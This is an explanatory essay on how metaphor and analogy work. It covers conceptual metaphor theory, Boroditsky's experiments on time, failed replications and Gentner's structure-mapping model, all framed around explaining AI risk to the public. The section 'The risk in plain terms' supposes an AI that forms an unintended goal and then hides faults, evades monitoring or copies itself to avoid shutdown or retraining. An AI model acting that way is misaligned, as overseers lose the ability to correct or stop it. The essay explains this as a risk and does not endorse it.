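# Metaphor and analogy in explaining complex ideas, and what they can do for explaining AI risk

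## What are metaphor and analogy, and why is AI risk hard to explain without them?

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as in "crime is a virus". An analogy compares two things that share a pattern of relations, even if their parts look nothing alike. People use both to explain unfamiliar things. Teachers compare electric current to water in pipes, and climate researchers compare the atmosphere to a bathtub. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such comparisons for decades, but they still disagree about how the comparisons work and how often they change anyone's mind.

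Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is hard to explain this way. Some researchers and developers think that future AI systems could do severe harm on a large scale, and that people could lose the ability to correct or stop them. "AI risk" here means the chance of such harm. Experts disagree about how large the risk is, and people on every side rely on comparisons to make their case to non-specialists.

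### Telling the comparisons apart

Everyday speech runs several kinds of comparison together. These sentences are about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

| Kind | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | A language model is a library. |
| Simile | A language model is like a library. |
| Analogy | Training a language model is like breeding dogs: people select for the behaviour they want, and they get whatever inner workings happen to produce it. |
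| Literal comparison | ChatGPT is like Claude: developers trained both on huge amounts of text, and both answer questions in words. |
| Example | Some computer programs write fluent text. ChatGPT is one. |

The metaphor is literally false, since a language model has no shelves and lends no books. The simile adds "like", which makes it easier to defend, but the hearer still has to work out how a model resembles a library. The dog-breeding analogy makes the relevant similarity explicit, and it doesn't depend on a puppy itself resembling a computer program. A literal comparison requires much more similarity. In *Analogical Reasoning*, the psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012) use two dishwashers, which look alike and work alike, to illustrate this. Citing ChatGPT as an example involves no comparison, because ChatGPT belongs to the class it illustrates.

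The line between metaphor and analogy is blurry in practice. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans what AI is like, and one of the metaphors they collected was "AI is a library." The wording alone doesn't show whether the speaker has in mind a single shared property (both contain a lot of information) or a whole pattern of relations between a reader, a catalogue and a collection.

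Gentner and Smith also treat mere surface similarity as a separate case. A dishwasher can look like a clothes dryer although the two machines work differently. Such similarity is more misleading with AI. A chatbot's message can look exactly like a colleague's email, but that resemblance alone is poor evidence that a similar process produced it.

### The parts of an analogy

The bathtub analogy, which Gentner and Smith take from Sterman and colleagues at MIT, is useful for learning the terms. The bathtub is the source, the familiar thing the comparison draws on. The atmosphere is the target, the less familiar thing being explained. The mapping is the set of matches between them: water in the tub corresponds to carbon dioxide in the air, the tap to emissions, and the drain to the processes that remove carbon dioxide.

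The mapping lets a hearer try applying what they know about the tub to the atmosphere. The water level falls only if water drains out faster than it runs in, so the amount of carbon dioxide should fall only if removal exceeds emissions. This is a candidate inference, something true of the source that the mapping suggests may also be true of the target. In this case the inference is correct. It implies that the amount of carbon dioxide keeps rising if countries cut their emissions but still emit more than natural and artificial processes remove, a consequence that is easy to miss without the tub.

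Other inferences from the bathtub analogy fail. A bathtub responds within minutes when someone turns off the tap and pulls the plug, but the atmosphere takes several decades to show a comparable change. This difference is a disanalogy because it blocks something a hearer might otherwise infer, that the world could wait and then fix the problem quickly. Many other differences block no inference of interest. For example, Gentner and Smith point out that nobody concludes from the analogy that pouring bubble bath into the atmosphere would make for a pleasant evening.

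People can't tell the good inference from the bad one by looking at the analogy alone. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, classes analogy as an inductive process, so its inferences aren't guaranteed to be true and people have to check them against what they know about the target. Climate scientists can do that with measurements, but there is much less to check against for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

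### What the hearer builds

People often say that a good comparison "transmits" a concept or "gets it across". In *The conduit metaphor*, the linguist Michael Reddy (1979) noticed that English speakers often describe communication this way, as if a speaker packs ideas into words, the words travel down a pipe, and the hearer unpacks them. Much of his evidence came from instructors' comments on students' essays. *The “Conduit Metaphor” Revisited* (Grady) reprints some of his examples, in which it is difficult to "put this concept into words", a man's thought is "buried" in dense paragraphs, and your real feelings are "getting through to me". Reddy counted about 140 such expressions and only 30 to 40 that avoid the metaphor. Later linguists made it a standard case of a conceptual metaphor, a lasting mapping in thought between two areas of experience.

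Reddy thought the picture was wrong, because words are sounds and marks with nothing inside them. To illustrate how communication works instead, Reddy told a story about people who live in separate sectors of a walled compound shaped like a wheel. Each sector has its own plants, rocks and water. The residents never meet or see each other's surroundings, and can only exchange sheets of paper through a machine at the hub. Alex, who lives among trees, builds a wooden rake and sends out the plans. Bob, who lives among rocks, makes the head out of stone. His rake is so heavy that he assumes it is meant for digging up boulders, so he turns it into a two-pronged pickaxe and sends back the new plans. Curt, who has a swamp to clear, ends up with a hoe, and Don with a hook for landing fish. They can eventually arrive at the same tool, but only through a laborious series of exchanges in which they guess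 at each other's surroundings.

Like Bob, listeners get the plans and build with the materials they have, which are their own memories and concepts. So a comparison to a bathtub works for people who know bathtubs.

Reddy's argument rests on word lists and a story that is itself an analogy, so it's fair to ask how much it supports. Grady finds gaps in the conduit picture, since English speakers don't conventionally "open" an essay to get at its ideas or send thoughts by "courier", as they should if they really understood communication as shipping packages. They also say that tree rings "contain" the story of a region, though nobody is sending anything. Grady also mentions the linguist Claudia Brugman's objection that Reddy's sample of text was too unusual to show that the metaphor is either pervasive or harmful. These are good objections to Reddy's account of English, but they don't affect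 the point about Bob, which is the one that matters for explanation.

On that account, a comparison "transmits" a concept only in the sense that hearers end up with something that works like the speaker's concept and yields the same inferences. Someone who nods at "the atmosphere is like a bathtub", or can repeat it, may have understood little. The speaker can find out by asking what happens to the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere if emissions fall slightly but still exceed removal. The level keeps rising, and a hearer who says it starts to fall has formed a different concept from the same comparison.

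### Four things a study can measure

A comparison might "work" in ways other than leading people to correct inferences. Researchers who test comparisons measure at least four outcomes, and a result on one is little evidence about the others.

Understanding is the ability to draw the right inferences about how something works. Someone who understands the argument about AI risk can say why a system that behaved well in testing might behave differently later. Belief is what a person thinks is true, including how likely they think a disaster is. Attitude is how a person evaluates the matter, and it covers worry, trust and support for a law. Action is what the person then does, such as writing to a legislator or giving up a product.

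Understanding the argument for AI risk, believing it, worrying about it and acting on it often don't go together. A sceptical computer scientist can follow every step of the argument and put the probability near zero, while a worried voter backs strict regulation with no idea of the mechanism. Someone can also understand, believe and worry, and still do nothing.

Cheng and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI and told participants that the exercise was "not about accuracy". They then measured trust in AI with three survey items and willingness to adopt it with five. Trust is an attitude, and stated willingness, though closer to action, is still self-reported. Such results can indicate how people feel about AI without showing whether their metaphors helped them understand it.

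### The risk in plain terms

Ordinary software consists of instructions that programmers wrote, and when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. Developers make a language model differently. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, run it on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, and score its output. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to improve the scores. After many rounds of this training, the system can write, program and plan. The developers don't choose the numbers individually, and nobody can yet use them to predict everything the system will do.

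Training acts on behaviour, and more than one goal can lie behind the same behaviour. Suppose that human graders score a system's answers. A system that steers towards true answers will do well. So will a system that steers towards answers that graders like, for as long as the graders miss the pleasing mistakes. The scores don't separate the two. Developers may therefore end up with a goal that they never intended, and discover it only when the system meets a situation in which truth and approval pull in different directions. ("Goal" means here a result that the system's behaviour steers towards in many different circumstances. It implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.)

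People normally switch off or alter a faulty machine. But a system that pursues a goal will usually achieve less of it if people shut the system down or retrain it to pursue something else. A system capable enough to predict this and act on the prediction might hide the fault, evade monitoring or copy itself to another computer. It would need only a goal and enough ability to do this, not a fear of death. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such systems.

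Every step of the argument is uncertain. Much of the dispute among experts is about how often training produces dangerous goals, whether developers' tests would catch them, and how capable a system would have to be for resistance to succeed.

### Why the plain terms are not enough

The easiest way to explain something unfamiliar is usually to point to an example, but there is no full-scale example of AI risk because no society has lost control of its machines. An explainer can describe a smaller incident, such as an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) getting around a restriction. But anyone who treats that incident as a sign of what a far more capable system would do is making an analogy. They are claiming that the same pattern holds across a very large difference in scale, and that claim needs the same checking as any other analogy.

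The mechanism is also abstract, with nothing to look at except numbers, and the plain account above is full of borrowed words. "Training" comes from animals and athletes, "goal" from human purposes, and "resistance" from people and armies. Removing all such words would leave mathematics that few non-specialists could follow. New technologies often get their first public descriptions this way. Cheng and colleagues recall that the early Internet was described as a "superhighway" and later as something to "surf".

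The probability of harm from AI is also disputed, whereas scientists agree on the part of the climate system that the bathtub is meant to explain. A comparison meant only to explain the mechanism of AI risk tends to hint at the odds as well. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes the danger sound grave. Comparing it to the Millennium bug, the computer date fault that caused little damage in 2000, makes it sound like a scare that will pass, but neither comparison includes an estimate of the probability.

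Explainers start with a public that is largely concerned already. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That goes a little beyond the question, which asked about concern and put both "could" and "potentially" in front of the threat. A person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 73% could describe how the threat might come about.

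In the same poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. There may be good reasons for that ranking, but it may also reflect how easy each danger is to explain. Everyone already knows the idea of a bad person with a powerful tool, while the argument about training and unintended goals takes several paragraphs.

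News coverage rarely has several paragraphs to spare for explaining AI risk. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report on a different poll and describe the danger in one sentence: powerful models "could evade human control and hurt humanity", a risk that was "once the stuff of science fiction". This is a fair short statement of the concern, but it doesn't explain how this could happen. Readers who know nothing about training have to fill that in themselves, and many will draw on films about robots that rebel. If an explainer offers no other comparison, they may keep thinking of the risk in terms of those films.

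## Do people think in metaphors, or only speak in them?

Reddy showed that English speakers talk about communication as if they were sending parcels, but a list of expressions can't show whether they also think of it that way. In *Metaphors We Live By* (2003, first published in 1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that they do, and that people think about most abstract subjects in metaphors. They called our ordinary conceptual system "fundamentally metaphorical in nature". Their account, conceptual metaphor theory, became the dominant modern theory of metaphor, and psychologists have disputed it ever since.

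The dispute matters to anyone who explains AI because, if people can think about an abstract subject only through metaphors, whoever supplies the metaphor for AI also determines much of what the public can think about it. If metaphors are only a way of speaking, the choice of metaphor is mostly a matter of style.

### One metaphor in full

Lakoff and Johnson's best-known example is ARGUMENT IS WAR (linguists write conceptual metaphors in capitals). Their evidence is a set of everyday expressions, which they compare to infer the mapping from war to argument.

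| In war | In an argument | What people say |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy | The person who disagrees | "I've never won an argument with him." |
| Ground that an army holds | A claim that someone maintains | "Your claims are indefensible." |
| An assault | An objection | "He attacked every weak point in my argument." |
| Accurate fire | A criticism that applies | "His criticisms were right on target." |
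| A plan of campaign | A way of making the case | "If you use that strategy, he'll wipe you out." |

These sentences are ordinary speech, and most speakers never notice a metaphor in them. Lakoff and Johnson take this as a sign of how deeply the metaphor shapes the way people think.

Once people map war onto argument, they can use facts about war to draw conclusions about arguments. Wars have sides, so the other person is an opponent. An army that can't hold its ground retreats to a better position, so an arguer drops one claim and tries another. Wars end in victory or defeat, so somebody must have lost the argument. Lakoff and Johnson call these conclusions entailments, which are similar to the candidate inferences about the atmosphere drawn from the bathtub. Lakoff and Johnson also think people act on entailments. Although there is no physical battle, people who argue plan strategies, defend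 positions and feel they are losing ground.

By highlighting the part of arguing that resembles a battle, the metaphor hides other parts. Someone who argues with you is also giving you their time, perhaps to reach an understanding, and people tend to lose sight of that when they are busy defending themselves. Lakoff and Johnson ask readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, with performers who try to be balanced and pleasing to watch. They admit that outsiders probably wouldn't recognise it as arguing.

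No metaphor maps every feature of one concept onto another. English speakers use TIME IS MONEY when they talk of spending, saving and wasting time, but nobody can get back an hour they spent badly or deposit one in a bank.

The famous example ARGUMENT IS WAR is open to doubt. Vervaeke and Kennedy pointed out that expressions of this kind fit more than one underlying metaphor. Chess players, for instance, also attack, defend, plan strategies and win. The essay *Argument is War* takes up this criticism and concludes that many of the expressions come from a field of related concepts rather than a single source. Lakoff and Johnson modified their own account in a 2003 afterword, after readers objected that most people learn to argue before they know anything about war. They now trace the metaphor to ARGUMENT IS STRUGGLE, which they think children pick up when they struggle physically against their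 parents, with words later becoming part of the struggle. The psychologist Raymond Gibbs, who defends the theory, concedes in *Evaluating Conceptual Metaphor Theory* (2011) that linguists typically give no explicit criteria for inferring one conceptual metaphor rather than another from a set of expressions.

### Why theories have foundations but no windows

The revision from war to struggle reflects a larger change in the theory. In 1980 Lakoff and Johnson could only guess where conceptual metaphors come from. In 1997 the linguist Joseph Grady proposed that the elaborate ones consist of simpler "primary metaphors", each of which grows out of two experiences that regularly occur together. A baby feels warm when a parent holds it, and so learns to connect affection with warmth. People see the level rise as they pour water into a glass, and this leads to the metaphor MORE IS UP, as in "prices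 rose". Christopher Johnson studied how children learn to use "see" and found a stage at which the word involves both seeing and knowing, as in "See what I spilled". Children only later use it for knowing alone, as in "see what I mean".

Lakoff and Johnson expect many primary metaphors to be universal, because people everywhere have much the same bodies, and complex metaphors to vary with culture. Gibbs reports some support from comparisons of languages. Both English and Chinese speakers describe thinking as moving, seeing and handling objects, but Chinese tradition places the mind in the heart, while English speakers place it in the brain.

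Primary metaphors also help explain why people carry over some features of a source and ignore the rest. People say that a theory has foundations or that it collapses, but they don't usually talk about its windows. On Grady's analysis, THEORIES ARE BUILDINGS combines two primary metaphors, that persisting is remaining upright and that abstract structure is physical structure, and neither involves windows.

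Lakoff had an earlier answer to the same question, the invariance principle. It holds that a metaphor preserves the basic spatial structure of its source, such as a path with a start and an end, or a container with an inside and an outside. In "I got sidetracked on my way to a PhD", the degree is the destination and the student is the traveller, but nothing corresponds to the traveller's luggage. Lakoff later added that the result must be consistent with the target's own structure. We can speak of giving someone an idea without implying that we lose it, as we would a diamond, because what we know about ideas overrides the metaphor on that point.

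### A strong claim and a weak one

That last condition matters because "people think in metaphors" can mean two different things, which the psychologist Gregory Murphy separated in 1996.

The strong claim is that abstract concepts are built from metaphors and have no structure of their own. On this view, people understand and reason about theories only through what they know about buildings. The weak claim is that people have a separate concept of a theory, with its own content, but that talk of foundations and collapse can influence that concept and guide their reasoning.

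McGlone (2007), in *What is the explanatory value of a conceptual metaphor?*, gives two reasons to reject the strong claim. First, people who understood theories only as buildings couldn't tell the two apart. People need at least some independent idea of what a theory is before they can match its parts to anything. Second, such people should sometimes make silly mistakes, such as wondering about a theory's hallways or sprinkler system, but real people rarely if ever do.

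Gibbs replies that this misunderstands the theory, which never required people to map everything. Invariance and primary metaphors explain why the sprinklers aren't mapped. That answers the second point, at least in part, but makes the first harder to escape. A rule that a metaphor must respect the target's own structure works only if the target has some, and the strong claim denies that. Some of Lakoff and Johnson's sentences read like the strong claim, but it isn't clear that they ever fully held it, since their book describes argument as only "partially structured" by war.

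### Next Wednesday's meeting

Lera Boroditsky, then a psychologist at Stanford, designed experiments to test the two claims against each other. The experiments were about time, which English speakers describe spatially in two conflicting ways. In "We are coming up on Christmas", people move towards the future, while in "Christmas is coming up", people stand still and events move towards them.

The two pictures of time lead to different answers to a simple question. Suppose someone has moved next Wednesday's meeting forward two days. Which day is it on now? If you picture yourself moving through time, forward means towards the future, so the meeting is on Friday. If you picture events moving towards you, forward means the direction they travel, so the meeting is on Monday.

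In *Metaphoric structuring*, Boroditsky (2000) gave the question to 98 students. Some had just answered four true-or-false questions about pictures. In one set of pictures, an observer moved along a path past stationary objects, and in the other, the objects moved. Although the pictures had nothing to do with time, 73% of the students who had seen the moving observer said Friday, while 69% of those who had seen moving objects said Monday. Students who saw no pictures split almost evenly, with 54% saying Friday.

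So thinking about space can affect how people think about time, but this doesn't establish the strong claim that people must use spatial concepts whenever they think about time. If they must, then answering questions about time should bring those concepts to mind and change how people think about space.

In the second experiment, with 302 students, Boroditsky tested whether spatial questions influence answers about time, and also the reverse. Spatial questions influenced answers about time as before, with 64% of answers matching the earlier pictures. For the reverse test, students answered questions about days of the week, then looked at a picture of identical objects arranged from near to far and said which was "ahead". The questions about time had no detectable effect on these answers, 47% of which matched, about what chance would produce. The same questions did influence later answers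 about time, so they weren't simply too weak to have an effect.

A third experiment measured how quickly 53 students answered true-or-false questions on a computer. Each question followed two others that took either the same perspective or the opposite one. Students answered questions about time 129 milliseconds faster when the preceding spatial questions took the same perspective, but matching questions about time did not make them faster on questions about space.

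Boroditsky concluded that people can use spatial concepts to think about time but don't need to. She suggests that people who map space onto time often enough store the result as part of what they know about time, and then no longer have to consult space. This evidence against the strong claim is more persuasive because it comes from a researcher sympathetic to the theory, but it is fairly thin. In the second experiment, which compared the two directions, 46 of 72 answers matched in one group and 34 of 72 in the other. That difference is only just statistically significant on an ordinary test. The third experiment shows the same asymmetry, again by a modest margin.

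The basic effect has appeared in other settings, including an airport, where Boroditsky and Michael Ramscar later asked people the question about the meeting. Travellers who had just flown in were more likely to say Friday than people who had come to meet someone. *The psychological reality of spatio temporal metaphors* (Athanasopoulos, Samuel and Bylund, 2017) reviews this research on motion through time and a second body of work on the direction in which people lay out events.

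The evidence about the direction in which people picture time is more mixed. Mandarin speakers use vertical words for time as well as horizontal ones. In an early study, Boroditsky found that they answered questions about the order of months faster after looking at vertical arrangements, while English speakers were faster after horizontal ones. Gibbs notes that Chen failed to reproduce some of these findings in 2007. Boroditsky and colleagues (2011), in *English and Mandarin speakers think about time*, used a different task and again found Mandarin speakers more likely than English speakers to think of time vertically.

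A difference between two populations could come from something other than metaphor, such as the direction people learn to read. Training experiments avoid this problem. In *New space-time metaphors foster new mental representations of time*, Hendricks and Boroditsky taught English speakers to talk about time vertically, with one group putting earlier events above and the other putting them below. They then gave both groups a test that didn't involve the new expressions, and they report that the metaphors had changed how people represented time. This is probably the most direct evidence that a metaphor can shape thought and not only reflect it.

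### Warm cups and clean hands

If affection and warmth become connected in infancy, a warm object might make an adult more affectionate. Social psychologists ran many experiments on ideas like this in the 2000s, and Gibbs relies on them heavily. In one, people who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a fictitious person to be warmer in character than people who had held a cold one. In another, people judged behaviour more harshly in a dirty work area than in a clean one. People who had recalled something immoral they had done were more likely to choose an antiseptic wipe as a free gift. Other researchers reported that job candidates seemed more serious when the person assessing them held a heavy clipboard.

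These results were surprising, easy to remember and exactly what the theory seemed to predict. Other researchers have since tried and failed to repeat several of them.

Christopher Chabris and colleagues repeated the coffee experiment in 2019 with 128 people instead of the original 41, and found an effect close to zero. In 2014 David Johnson and colleagues used the original materials and much larger samples to repeat two experiments in which thinking about cleanliness, or washing one's hands, had made moral judgements milder. They found almost no effect. A large replication project in 2018 included the heavy clipboard experiment, which also failed to replicate.

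The failures remove the evidence that a passing sensation in the hand changes an adult's opinion of a stranger, but they don't refute primary metaphors. Children may still learn to connect warmth with affection, and English speakers do talk about "warm" people. Gibbs also cites experiments with a different method, in which people recognised positive words faster near the top of a screen and negative words faster near the bottom. The failures with cups and clipboards don't necessarily apply to those experiments, but they are a reason to want replications before relying on the results.

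### Arguing in a circle

McGlone's main complaint is that the theory's original evidence is used in a circular way. People's use of building words to talk about theories is taken as evidence that they think of theories as buildings. That way of thinking is then used to explain why they choose those words, so the explanation adds nothing.

He adds that intuitions about what a phrase "really" means are unreliable. In experiments by Keysar and Bly, people read the old British idiom "the goose hangs high" in a story that suggested either success or failure. Whichever meaning they learned, they found it hard to believe that anyone could take the phrase the other way. A linguist could easily supply a conceptual metaphor for either reading, explaining success by the idea that high is good and failure by the fact that the goose is dead.

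To avoid circular reasoning, McGlone says researchers should take three steps, which are to find a metaphor in one culture's language, find another culture that uses a different one, and then show that the two groups reason differently in a nonverbal task. In 2007 he thought nobody had gone past the first step.

Gibbs answers that many researchers had, and he cites comparisons of languages, gestures and social psychology experiments. In one example, a student talking about honesty held her hand flat and vertical as she said "truth", as if truth were straight, though she said nothing about straightness. But a gesture that accompanies speech isn't fully independent of it, and some of the social psychology findings have failed to replicate since Gibbs wrote. He also asks why, if people don't think of love as a journey, so many separate phrases about crossroads, dead ends and spinning wheels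 fit together so well, and critics do need some explanation for that.

The circularity objection is a good one against Lakoff and Johnson's 1980 argument, which they describe as resting primarily on linguistic evidence. The objection is now much weaker for metaphors about time, because Boroditsky's pictures contained no such metaphors and still changed participants' answers. Her early comparison of English and Mandarin speakers did not meet McGlone's third step, because the participants were judging sentences, but the later training study comes close. The objection is much harder to dismiss for metaphors about theories, love and argument.

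### Similar structure without any metaphor

Murphy offered a rival explanation of the same facts. In this account, people understand space directly, from experience, and also understand time directly. Both involve things in an order along a line, so the two concepts have a similar structure. People notice the similarity and borrow words from one for the other. The metaphor results from the similarity rather than creating it. The pictures in Boroditsky's first experiment would only have made one ordering easier to bring to mind than the other.

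Boroditsky has three replies. First, the influence runs from space to time but not from time to space, whereas a mere similarity ought to work in both directions. Second, speakers of languages with different metaphors seem to think about time differently, which shouldn't happen if metaphors have no effect on concepts. Third, everyday metaphors are asymmetric. People describe ideas as food ("I can't swallow that claim") but hardly ever describe food as ideas. Murphy had suggested that this is because people want to talk about some topics more than others, such as love more than journeys. Boroditsky points out that American households surely talk more about meatloaf than about mental representation.

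McGlone isn't convinced. He draws on the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who suggested that both space and time might depend on a more general system of ordering that is just easier to see in talk about space. Boroditsky had anticipated this and reasoned that if space is more closely connected to such a system than time is, spatial questions should prepare people for questions about time better than other questions about time do. In her third experiment, the two kinds of question helped about equally, by 129 and 130 milliseconds. That counts against the version she tested, but an experiment with 53 students can't rule out a small difference, and someone could propose a general system without that implication.

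The disagreement is therefore about how people came to have their concept of time, and the experiments can't fully settle it. The evidence supports the weak claim whether metaphors formed that concept or only draw on a similarity that was already there, because prompting people with different spatial pictures changes the day on which they expect the meeting. The strong claim has no comparable support. Experiments that describe crime as a virus or a beast test the weak claim in politics, where people already have opinions that can weaken a metaphor's effect.

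Boroditsky's account also suggests that a metaphor is likely to matter most where experience leaves a question open. Everyone learns from experience that time goes one way and that moments don't return. Experience doesn't show whether we move through time or time moves past us, and that is where her pictures had their effect. She proposes that metaphors supply relations of this kind, possibly by the same process as analogies. Most people have little direct experience of how developers train an AI system, so a metaphor may have more gaps to fill there than for time. None of these experiments tested that.

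### Stock phrases and fresh ones

Even if metaphors can guide thought, they may not do so every time someone uses one. Gibbs and Nandini Nayak gave people a story in which Mary waits for her husband to come home and help with a dinner party. In one version she is fuming and the pressure is building up, and readers strongly preferred the ending in which she "blew her top". In another she prowls and growls, and they preferred that she "bit his head off". But when Glucksberg and colleagues timed people reading the same stories, they read the matching endings no faster than the mismatched ones. Readers seem to recognize the underlying metaphor when asked to judge the wording, but not to rely on it when they are just reading.

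McGlone's own experiments used sentences such as "Dr. Moreland's lecture was a three-course meal for the mind". According to the theory, readers should interpret this through the metaphor IDEAS ARE FOOD. When he asked people to paraphrase it, they wrote that the lecture was good or that there was a lot of it, and rarely mentioned anything like cooking or digestion. Reading first that a book was "a goldmine" helped them understand the sentence, but reading that it was "a snack" didn't.

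Gibbs offers a partial defence. He says that the theory mainly concerns expressions that don't mention their target, such as "I don't see the point", and may not apply to sentences that openly call one thing another. He also separates why a phrase means what it does from what happens in a reader's head at that moment. Both distinctions are reasonable, but the second gives up much of the theory's original claim. Lakoff had written that people use the system of conceptual metaphors "constantly and automatically", and if a metaphor explains only the history of a phrase, we learn little from it about the people who use the phrase now.

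People seem more likely to think in a metaphor when its wording is fresh. Keysar and colleagues wrote two versions of a story about Stan and Jake, who argue whenever they meet. One version used stock phrases, so that Jake "shoots down" Stan's arguments. In the other, Stan launches "verbal grenades" and Jake fortifies his barracks. Both began by stating that an argument follows the conduct of war and ended with "Sirens wail every time they meet." People read that last sentence faster after the version with fresh wording. Other experimenters have since found that stock phrases can help too, if they draw on the same source as the new metaphor, so stock and fresh wording don't differ sharply in their effects.

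AI vocabulary is now full of stock phrases. A reader told that developers "trained" a model probably understands the word directly, without picturing a dog or an athlete, just as few people picture gunfire when someone shoots down an argument. An explainer who wants readers to draw on what they know about training dogs will probably have to mention dogs explicitly.

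## How does an analogy carry structure from one subject to another?

When people say that a theory has foundations, they use some of what they know about buildings and ignore the rest, such as windows. Every comparison needs a selection like this, because the source (here, buildings) has far more properties than the speaker means to carry over. Gentner (1983) proposed general rules for how people make this selection in *Structure-Mapping*. In *Analogical Cognition*, a survey for philosophers, Bach calls her theory the most widely accepted account of analogy.

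In the analogy "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", all that counts is that the second number is twice the first. The analogy is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Gentner grants that more shared features make a better literal comparison, but this rule fails for even the simplest analogies.

### From the solar system to the atom

Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus as a planet circles the sun. (Physicists have since given up the orbits, but the model is still a good illustration.)

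She divides what a person knows about the solar system into objects (the sun and the planet) and three kinds of statement about them. An attribute describes one object, such as YELLOW (sun). A relation connects two or more objects, such as REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, usually as cause and effect.

People who hear that the atom is like the solar system pair the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. When they carry over what they know about the solar system, they drop attributes and try to keep relations. If there are too many relations to keep, they prefer those that belong to a connected system, a rule Gentner calls the systematicity principle.

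| Statement about the solar system | Kind | Carried over to the atom? |
|---|---|---|
| YELLOW (sun) | Attribute | No |
| HOTTER THAN (sun, planet) | Relation | No |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN (sun, planet) | Relation | Yes |
| ATTRACTS (sun, planet) | Relation | Yes |
| REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun) | Relation | Yes |
| CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)] | Higher-order relation | Yes |

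In the second and third rows, the sun is hotter and more massive than the planet. Both facts are true and have the same form, yet only one carries over. Changing each fact shows why. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. If the attraction were weaker, the distance between them would grow. But a cooler sun wouldn't change the orbits, so its heat isn't part of the system.

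The connections come from physics. The force between the sun and the planet is F = G·m₁·m₂/R², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. The electrical force between the nucleus and the electron has the same form, F = k·q₁·q₂/R², with charges in place of masses. In both cases an object's acceleration is the force divided by its own mass, so the lighter object moves more. Gentner thinks ordinary hearers need only a vague sense that force, mass and motion depend on one another, and she doesn't assume they know the equations.

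The rules don't depend on what the statements are about. Suppose someone explains how a house loses heat in winter by comparing heat to water in a vessel. The hearer knows that the vessel has a lid and that water runs out if someone punctures the vessel. The second fact is the useful one. Gentner didn't need a rule that favours causes, because a causal statement has more layers than a plain description, and systematicity favours it for that reason alone.

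She intended these rules for analogies, but many metaphors follow them too. When Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he doesn't mean that she is yellow, hot or gaseous. But "she's a giraffe" conveys little besides an attribute, height, so not every metaphor drops attributes.

### Running the match by hand

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a computer program. The program receives two lists of symbolic statements, one for each subject, and has no other information about either. They gave it these statements for the atom example, put here in plain words.

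| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planet. | The nucleus attracts the electron. |
| The sun has more mass than the planet. | The nucleus has more mass than the electron. |
| The planet revolves around the sun. | The electron revolves around the nucleus. |
| Gravity causes the attraction. | Opposite charges cause the attraction. |
| The attraction and the difference in mass together cause the planet to revolve. | |
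| The sun is hotter than the planet. | |

The program begins by finding local matches, without checking whether they fit together. It pairs any two statements that use the same relation, so "attracts" goes with "attracts" and "revolves" with "revolves". The atom has only one "greater than" statement, about mass, and the program pairs it with both the sun's greater mass and the sun's greater temperature. It also pairs the sun's mass with both the mass of the nucleus and the mass of the electron. It rejects a match between the two statements about what causes the attraction, because gravity and opposite charges don't match.

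Next it merges the local matches into the largest consistent clusters it can. Each item can have only one partner, and two statements can match only if the things they mention also match. This produces three interpretations. The first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, and keeps mass, attraction and revolution. The second pairs the same objects but matches the sun's greater heat with the nucleus's greater mass. The third matches the sun's mass with the electron's, which is backwards.

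The program then scores each interpretation. Every match receives some initial evidence and passes 80% of its total down to the matches beneath it, so matches inside a deep structure accumulate more evidence. The first interpretation scores 6.03, the second 4.04 and the third 1.87. Falkenhainer and colleagues note that heat would matter if someone were using the solar system to explain a home heating system.

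Finally, the program works out candidate inferences for each interpretation. It looks for unmatched statements about the source that are connected to something already matched, and rewrites them for the target. The fifth row of the table becomes the inference that attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve around the nucleus, which is what Rutherford's analogy is supposed to convey.

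By the same rules, the program should also infer that gravity causes the nucleus to attract the electron, though Falkenhainer and colleagues don't discuss this. The statement about gravity has no match of its own, but it is attached to "attracts", which does. The inference is false, since the gravity between a nucleus and an electron is about 10³⁹ times weaker than the electrical force. The program has a check that discards an inference, such as that the planet has more mass than the sun, if it merely reverses a fact already in the program. The check doesn't catch the gravity inference, which only adds a second cause for the same attraction.

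This is by design, since Falkenhainer and colleagues call every candidate inference a surmise and leave the checking to other programs. But systematicity measures how coherent a comparison is, and a false inference can be as coherent as a true one. Here, the true and false inferences are both causal statements attached to the same match.

If a statement about the source mentions an object with no counterpart in the target, the program invents a placeholder for it. Falkenhainer and colleagues compare this to physicists proposing the ether. Other waves need a medium, so physicists supposed that light needed one too, but the ether turned out not to exist.

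### Tams and robots

Some evidence suggests that people follow the same rules. Gentner reports early studies in which people wrote down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. They mostly wrote about relations, and they rated an analogy as more apt when they had found more relations in it. Falkenhainer and colleagues also compared their program's results with people's judgements of stories. In one story, a hawk called Karla gives some of her feathers to a hunter who has shot at her, and he promises never to attack a hawk again. People thought this story was a sounder match for one about a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour than for one about an eagle and a sportsman, which has similar characters but a different plot. The program also scored the first match higher, at 22.4 compared with 16.8.

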